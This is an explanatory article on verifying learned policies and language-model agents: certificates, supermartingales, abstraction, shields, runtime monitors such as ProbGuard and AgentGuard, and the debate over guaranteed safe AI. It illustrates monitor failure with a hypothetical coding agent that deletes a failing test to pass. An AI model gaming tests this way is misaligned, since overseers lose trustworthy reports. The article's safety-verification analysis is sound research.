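Some systems can be proved safe even though the general problem is undecidable. One way to prove that a policy stays safe forever is to find an invariant, a set of safe states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. The algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues begins with the starting states and keeps adding those reachable in one more step, stopping if a step adds nothing new. It can also begin with all states and apply the step repeatedly to see whether only safe ones remain.

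They tested this on policies that balance a pole on a moving cart, with four limits on the pole's angle. A policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons passed, and each check took at most 12 seconds. A policy with one layer of 16 neurons failed the check within three seconds. For a policy with one layer of 32 neurons, the check took 41 seconds for one angle limit and over two hours for another, and timed out at 10,000 seconds for the other two. The two-layer policy also has 32 recurrent neurons, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to the running time.

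The algorithm shows that a policy may never reach its goal by finding a run that returns to exactly the same state without reaching the goal. The environment can then repeat this loop forever. For a pendulum that must swing upright, searches of up to 20 steps took at most about three minutes for a policy with 10 neurons, but between 36 minutes and almost two hours for one with 20 neurons.

### Which memories can occur?

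A recurrent policy's action depends on both the current observation and the numbers in its memory. Many combinations of these numbers never occur in any run, so a verifier that allows all of them can report failures that are impossible.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) record the memory contents that a recurrent policy has in each state during training, and use them to train a second network to tell possible contents from impossible ones. They then sample random memory contents, keep those that the second network accepts, and estimate the fraction for which the policy picks a bad action. Computing this fraction exactly is #P-hard.

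In their navigation tasks, a bad action is one that leads to a collision. The table compares their method, using a million samples, with a slower one that computes the fraction by propagating bounds. The margin of error holds with 99% confidence.

| Grid | Numbers in memory | Bound propagation | Sampling | Estimated bad fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 216 s | 0.03 s | 1.4% ± 1.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 1,051 s | 0.02 s | 13.4% ± 1.1 |
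| 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.02 s | 0.8% ± 2.6 |

Without the classifier, the estimate for the smallest grid was 23.9%, so nearly all the failures included in it came from impossible memory states. The method also worked for two agents pushing a box together, with up to 32 numbers in memory.

These percentages are not the probability of a collision in use, because the samples give all possible memory contents the same weight, although the agent may encounter some of them constantly and others almost never. The guarantee also relies on the training data covering the histories that matter. For the largest grid, the margin of error is three times the estimate, so the true fraction could be above 3%. Running the policy in a simulator and counting the collisions measures the probability over whole runs directly.

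### Few methods cover several steps

The survey by Marzari and colleagues classifies more than 15 entries by whether they check a single decision or a longer run, and only three cover several steps. Two of these rely on certificates from control theory, and the third replaces the network with a simplified model. The list omits COOL-MC and the method of Hosseini and colleagues, but it shows that most of the work has gone into checking single decisions.

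There are also no standard benchmarks for verifying a policy over several steps. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of modelling the environment, its uncertainty and the requirements over time. Run times from different papers are therefore hard to compare, because each paper uses its own environments and horizons.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add two difficulties. Their attention mechanism isn't piecewise linear, so the on-or-off argument for ReLUs doesn't apply. Transformers also read a history of varying length, so the set of possible inputs grows as the run continues. Marzari and colleagues list both as open problems.

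## What can still be guaranteed about learned agents?

Learned agents can still be given guarantees, but each method has a limitation. A certificate proves that a specification holds, but the search for one may fail. Abstractions give approximate probabilities instead of exact ones. Shields block a policy's dangerous actions without verifying the policy itself. All of these methods need a model of the environment. For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly had to fit the model to recorded behaviour, so the guarantee applies only to the fitted model, not to the agent.

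### Certificates for finite models

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, define certificates that a simple program can check without repeating the search that produced them. To prove an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching a target, a certificate gives every state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1. It is valid if

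B(x) ≤ x,

where B(x) contains the numbers that one round of value iteration computes from x. If x is valid, the true probability is at most x(s) in every state.

Take the claim that no policy makes the robot at the junction crash with probability above 0.1. The target is now the crash, and the certificate assigns 1 to the crash, 0 to the goal and 0.1 to the junction. The check at the junction takes one line per action:

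- Short: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1
- Long: 0.02 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.058

Neither result exceeds 0.1, so the claim holds for every policy. The linear program for reachability uses the same inequalities, but checking given numbers is much less work than finding them.

Lower bounds need more than the reversed inequality, x ≤ B(x). Suppose the robot may also "wait", and someone claims that it can reach the goal with probability 0.99. Waiting leads back to the junction, where the claimed value is 0.99, so the claim satisfies the inequality even though the true value is about 0.968. The certificate must therefore also give each state a rank that bounds the number of moves in which the process can reach the goal, using only actions that don't lower x on average. For x = 0.99, waiting is the only such action, and it never leaves the junction, so no finite rank exists and the check fails.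 For x = 0.967, going long qualifies, because 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.967 is about 0.9675. It can reach the goal in one move, so the junction gets rank 1 and the certificate is valid.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 benchmark instances, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes for each. Between them, exact policy iteration and a modified interval iteration solved and certified 396 instances. Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because rounding errors broke some of the inequalities. The modified version rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and mixes 5% of the old value into each new one.

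Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as plain policy iteration and 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and models with more than ten million usually timed out. A separate checker, proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, usually took at most 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Failed checks helped the researchers find bugs in their code. The step that turns a program into a list of states remains unverified.

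For a model given as an explicit list of states, finding a certificate takes only polynomial time, so the main benefit is protection against faulty software. Harder problems can't always have short certificates. The some-policy question for LTL, for example, is 2EXPTIME-complete and therefore not in NP, so its yes answers can't all have certificates checkable in polynomial time. For neural networks, a bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every safe network, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

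### Proofs over infinitely many states

If positions and speeds are continuous, a certificate cannot list a number for every state. A supermartingale certificate instead uses a function V on the states. V is never negative, it is at least 1 in every bad state, and from every other state its expected value does not increase after one step. The probability of ever reaching a bad state from a state s is then at most V(s).

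Suppose a robot drives along a ledge, d metres from the edge. Under its policy, each step takes it one metre further from the edge with probability 0.8 and one metre closer with probability 0.2. Let V(d) = 4^(−d), which is 1 at the edge and larger beyond it. After one step, the expected value is

0.8 · 4^(−(d+1)) + 0.2 · 4^(−(d−1)) = 0.2 · 4^(−d) + 0.8 · 4^(−d) = 4^(−d).

From five metres away, the robot therefore falls with probability at most 4^(−5), or about 0.001, however long it drives. The average of V over all runs starts at 4^(−5) and can't increase. If a larger share of the runs reached the edge, where V is at least 1, the average would exceed 4^(−5).

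Chatterjee and colleagues point out that supermartingales follow the same induction principle as their own certificates. The one line of algebra above covers infinitely many states.

A different kind of supermartingale proves that a process eventually reaches its goal. Suppose the robot's distance from a charging station is a whole number of metres and falls by at least 0.6 metres on average at each step until the robot arrives. From six metres away, the robot arrives with probability 1, after at most 6/0.6 = 10 steps on average.

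When a neural network chooses the actions, a formula as simple as 4^(−d) rarely works, so researchers often train a second network to serve as V. Training tests the inequality only at sampled states, but the proof requires it to hold at every state. One way to show this is to check the inequality on a grid of states and bound how fast the difference between its two sides can change between grid points. If the difference changes by at most 2 per metre, and every state is within 0.01 metres of a grid point, a margin of 0.02 at each grid point guarantees that the inequality holds everywhere.

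Halving the distance between grid points multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". A certificate found by hand can give a strong guarantee, but a learned one is another network that has to be verified. If training finds no valid certificate V, the policy may still be safe.

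### Smaller models

An abstraction merges many states into one and keeps a range of behaviour for the merged state. Suppose a robot's route crosses ten floor tiles, and on each tile it slips with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 that depends on the tile. An abstraction can treat all tiles alike and allow any probability in this range. The chance of at least one slip is then between 1 − 0.99¹⁰ and 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.096 to 0.263. These bounds prove that the chance is below 0.3 and disprove that it is below 0.05, but they don't settle whether it is below 0.15.

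A slightly larger model can settle whether the 0.15 limit holds. Suppose eight tiles are dry, with slip probabilities between 0.01 and 0.012, and two are wet, with probabilities between 0.028 and 0.03. The bounds tighten to 0.128 and 0.146, which proves that the limit holds.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates such splitting. It checks the small model first and, if that model violates the specification, tests whether the violation can also occur in the full model. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) calls an abstract counterexample feasible if concrete states can replace the merged ones, and spurious if they can't. A spurious counterexample helps identify which merged states to split.

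A single run of a probabilistic system is usually not enough for a counterexample, so one method uses whole strategies. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) instead uses trees of random outcomes. It checks a system one component at a time and uses counterexamples from one component to refine the abstraction of another. In its experiments, this could be significantly faster than checking the whole system at once.

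A learned policy adds its own imprecision. If "junction" stands for many exact positions, the network may take the short route from some of them and the long route from others, and the abstraction has to allow both. It can then show only that the robot reaches the goal with probability between 0.9 and 0.968.

The bounds hold only if the small model allows everything the real system can do. If the modeller overlooks the two wet tiles and treats all ten as dry, the upper bound becomes 1 − 0.988¹⁰, or 0.114, although the true probability is at least 0.128. Checking the calculation will not reveal the mistake, because every step is correct.

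### Shields

A shield blocks a policy's risky actions before they reach the environment. For each action, it uses a model to compute the lowest crash probability still achievable afterwards. For the robot at the junction, this is 0.1 after going short and 0.02/0.62, or about 0.032, after going long. A shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks "short", so the robot crashes with probability about 0.032 whatever its network proposes. This works even if the network has billions of weights, because the shield checks only the proposed action.

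The model needs to include only what affects safety. Suppose a warehouse robot can be in any of 100 cells at any of 4 speeds, and 20 yes-or-no facts describe its orders and parcels. The full model has 400 × 2²⁰ states, about 420 million. A shield against collisions with fixed shelves needs just the 400 combinations of cell and speed, if the other facts don't affect how the robot moves. If a heavy parcel lengthens the robot's braking distance, the model must also include the parcel's weight.

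Small risks can add up. If the limit allows an avoidable 1% risk at each of 100 decisions, the total risk can reach 63%. To limit the risk of a whole run, a shield has to track the risk already taken or allow only actions after which it can still guarantee that no crash occurs. It also has to intervene while a safe action is still available. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states.

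*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method on language-model agents that do household tasks. One example rule forbids the agent to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor estimates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold, which can happen well before the agent breaks the rule.

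When the monitor prompted the agent again, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37%, and task completion stayed at 80.4% of its original level. The strictest version, which halts the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but lowered task completion further. If an agent acted unsafely in 30 of 100 tasks, these reductions would leave about 10 and 2 unsafe tasks. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds. In driving scenarios, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. All these figures were measured on test scenarios and are not proved bounds.

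Some monitors use fixed rules instead of predictions. *VIGIL* (2026) intercepts each tool call by an agent and checks the agent's full history against temporal rules, such as a requirement to validate a file before using it. VIGIL assigns no probabilities, so it can enforce such a rule but can't estimate how likely the agent is to attempt a violation.

Other rules depend on detectors that make mistakes, such as a filter for personal data. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however the detectors' mistakes are correlated. Suppose private data leaks only if two filters both miss it, and the filters have individual miss probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.0002. But both may fail on the same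 unusual inputs, and then the probability can be as high as 0.01. On standard benchmarks, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones.

### Fitting a Markov model to a language-model agent

A language-model agent repeatedly chooses a tool, such as search or a compiler, and reads the result. Its next choice can depend on all the preceding text, so exact states rarely repeat. To estimate transition probabilities, researchers must first reduce the text to a few facts.

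In *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), the developer chooses these facts. The paper's example is RepairAgent, which fixes bugs using 14 tools. The suggested states include "Understand the bug", "Collect information", "Try to fix the bug", and separate final states for success and failure. AgentGuard records every tool call, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and passes the resulting MDP to Storm. Storm then computes quantities such as the highest probability of success and the lowest expected number of cycles. An alert can stop an agent that seems to be stuck in a loop.

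The maximum probability of success can overstate how often the agent succeeds, because it assumes the best possible choice of tools. In Koohestani's example, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the first choice led to a fix with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.8, the agent would succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, but Storm would compute a maximum of 0.8. Predicting what the agent will do requires including its choice frequencies in the model, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

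Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and doesn't report a measured guarantee. Koohestani says that this kind of monitoring can't prove anything about paths it hasn't observed, and also names the manual choice of states as a limitation. *TriCEGAR*, a follow-up by Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), learns the states from recorded runs, using trees of yes-or-no conditions.

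ProbGuard also describes states by yes-or-no conditions, but domain experts choose the conditions. With n conditions, there are at most 2^n states (1,024 for ten conditions), and the tool removes impossible combinations. It then fits a Markov chain and computes the probability of staying safe when starting from each state.

In the stove example, the agent moved from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or 16.85%. If those transitions were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 27% for the true probability.

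ProbGuard adds a small constant α to the count of every allowed transition, so transitions that never appear in the records still get a positive probability. With 184 observations and four allowed transitions, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%, if α is 1, and about 0.05% if α is 0.1. For rare failures, the estimate may therefore depend more on α than on the data.

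### Does the guarantee cover the agent?

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also analyse how many samples are needed for the fitted chain to be probably approximately correct under standard assumptions. One assumption behind any such chain is that its current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and more data doesn't help if this is false.

Suppose a coding agent's attempts to pass a test each fail with probability 1/2. The agent tries again after one failure but deletes the test after a second. If a Markov chain fitted to recorded runs has a single state "failed", the transitions from that state split evenly between success, another failure and deletion, so the chain gives a probability of 1/2 that the agent eventually deletes the test. This is correct after the first failure. After the second, deletion is certain, but the chain still gives 1/2, so a monitor that intervenes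 only above 1/2 would do nothing. Splitting the state into "failed once" and "failed twice" fixes this, but someone has to know that the distinction matters.

The guarantee therefore applies to the fitted chain. It extends to the agent only if the states capture the relevant history, the samples are representative, and the agent and its tasks don't change. A software update or a malicious web page can break these conditions. AgentGuard keeps updating its model for this reason, but even an updated model describes only past behaviour.

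*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the theory behind such models and derives automata from common designs for agents with limited memory. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also uses Markov chains, to study how reliable language-model agents are. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that agents with random behaviour need probabilistic guarantees, and describes ProbGuard's fitted chain in that context.

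A guarantee can cover a language model's own choices if the environment is a known MDP. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that works like COOL-MC, except that it describes each state to a language model in words and converts the model's answer into an action.

The policy must again be memoryless, so the method doesn't cover agents that keep their conversation history. The model must also give the same answer every time for the same state. The tool needs one answer per reachable state, so at one second per answer, the bridge-maintenance example, with its 27,856 states, would take almost eight hours.

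*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) represents text generation as a Markov chain and uses PRISM to check PCTL properties of the output. If the chain kept only the three most likely words at each position, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible texts of ten words and about 200 trillion of thirty words. The analysis is therefore limited to short texts and few alternatives at each position, and it does not cover what a tool does with the text afterwards.

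### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs a world model that describes the system's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the model. The verifier can also prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to describe everything, but it should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possible effects rather than too few. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

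Max Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as a drug without them is. In one of his examples, his group extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. They then proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The proof covers only the extracted program, so the guarantee applies in use only if that program replaces the network.

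Critics mostly object to the model and the specification. One proposed application is a machine that synthesises DNA and comes with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a fixed bound. The proof would need a world model that can predict what any new sequence could do in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced whole-cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. Even a perfect model of the human body would need data about the particular body, which is also hard to obtain.

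The specification can be just as difficult to write. A rule against spreading misinformation has to account for genuine photographs that mislead when shown out of context. Whether they mislead depends on who sees them, and a chatbot's developer doesn't know who that will be.

A proof must also describe the machine that is actually running. Engineers formally verified the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This verification could rule out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor or a failure elsewhere in the landing system. Someone who receives a proof about an online chatbot cannot directly check whether the server runs the verified version.

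In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and supports a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

Advocates answer that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so it doesn't matter that verifying arbitrary programs is undecidable. This answers many complexity objections well, but it is less helpful for the DNA machine. If nobody can predict the effects of a new sequence, a cautious model has to include the worst possible effects, and its upper bound on the risk may be close to 1. The machine would then be limited to sequences already known to be harmless.

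In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young separates computational barriers from those of information and physical engineering. He reports that even simplified versions of one computational problem, in which a system verifies the meaning of its own behaviour, are NP-complete. One way to tell the barriers apart is to ask whether a computer with unlimited speed and memory would remove them.

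| Objection | Would unlimited computing power remove it? |
|---|---|
| The model has too many states to list | yes |
| A long LTL formula takes doubly exponential time | yes |
| Checking a network over a region is NP-complete | yes |
| Reachability is undecidable for some systems | no, but a more restricted design can avoid it |
| The model leaves out a possible effect | no |
| Nobody can state the requirement precisely | no |
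| The machine in use differs from the one in the proof | no |

An overall guarantee can depend more on confidence in the model than on the bound proved within it. Suppose a proof shows that a violation has probability at most 0.001 in the model, and experts are 95% confident that the model covers everything relevant. If nothing is known about what happens when the model leaves something out, the overall bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. Reducing the proved bound to zero would lower the overall bound only to 0.05.

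For an agent that works entirely inside a computer system, the number of states may be a bigger obstacle to verification than the accuracy of the world model. If the agent only edits files, for example, the program that controls access can supply most of the world model, and the specification can be a list of files that the agent must never change.
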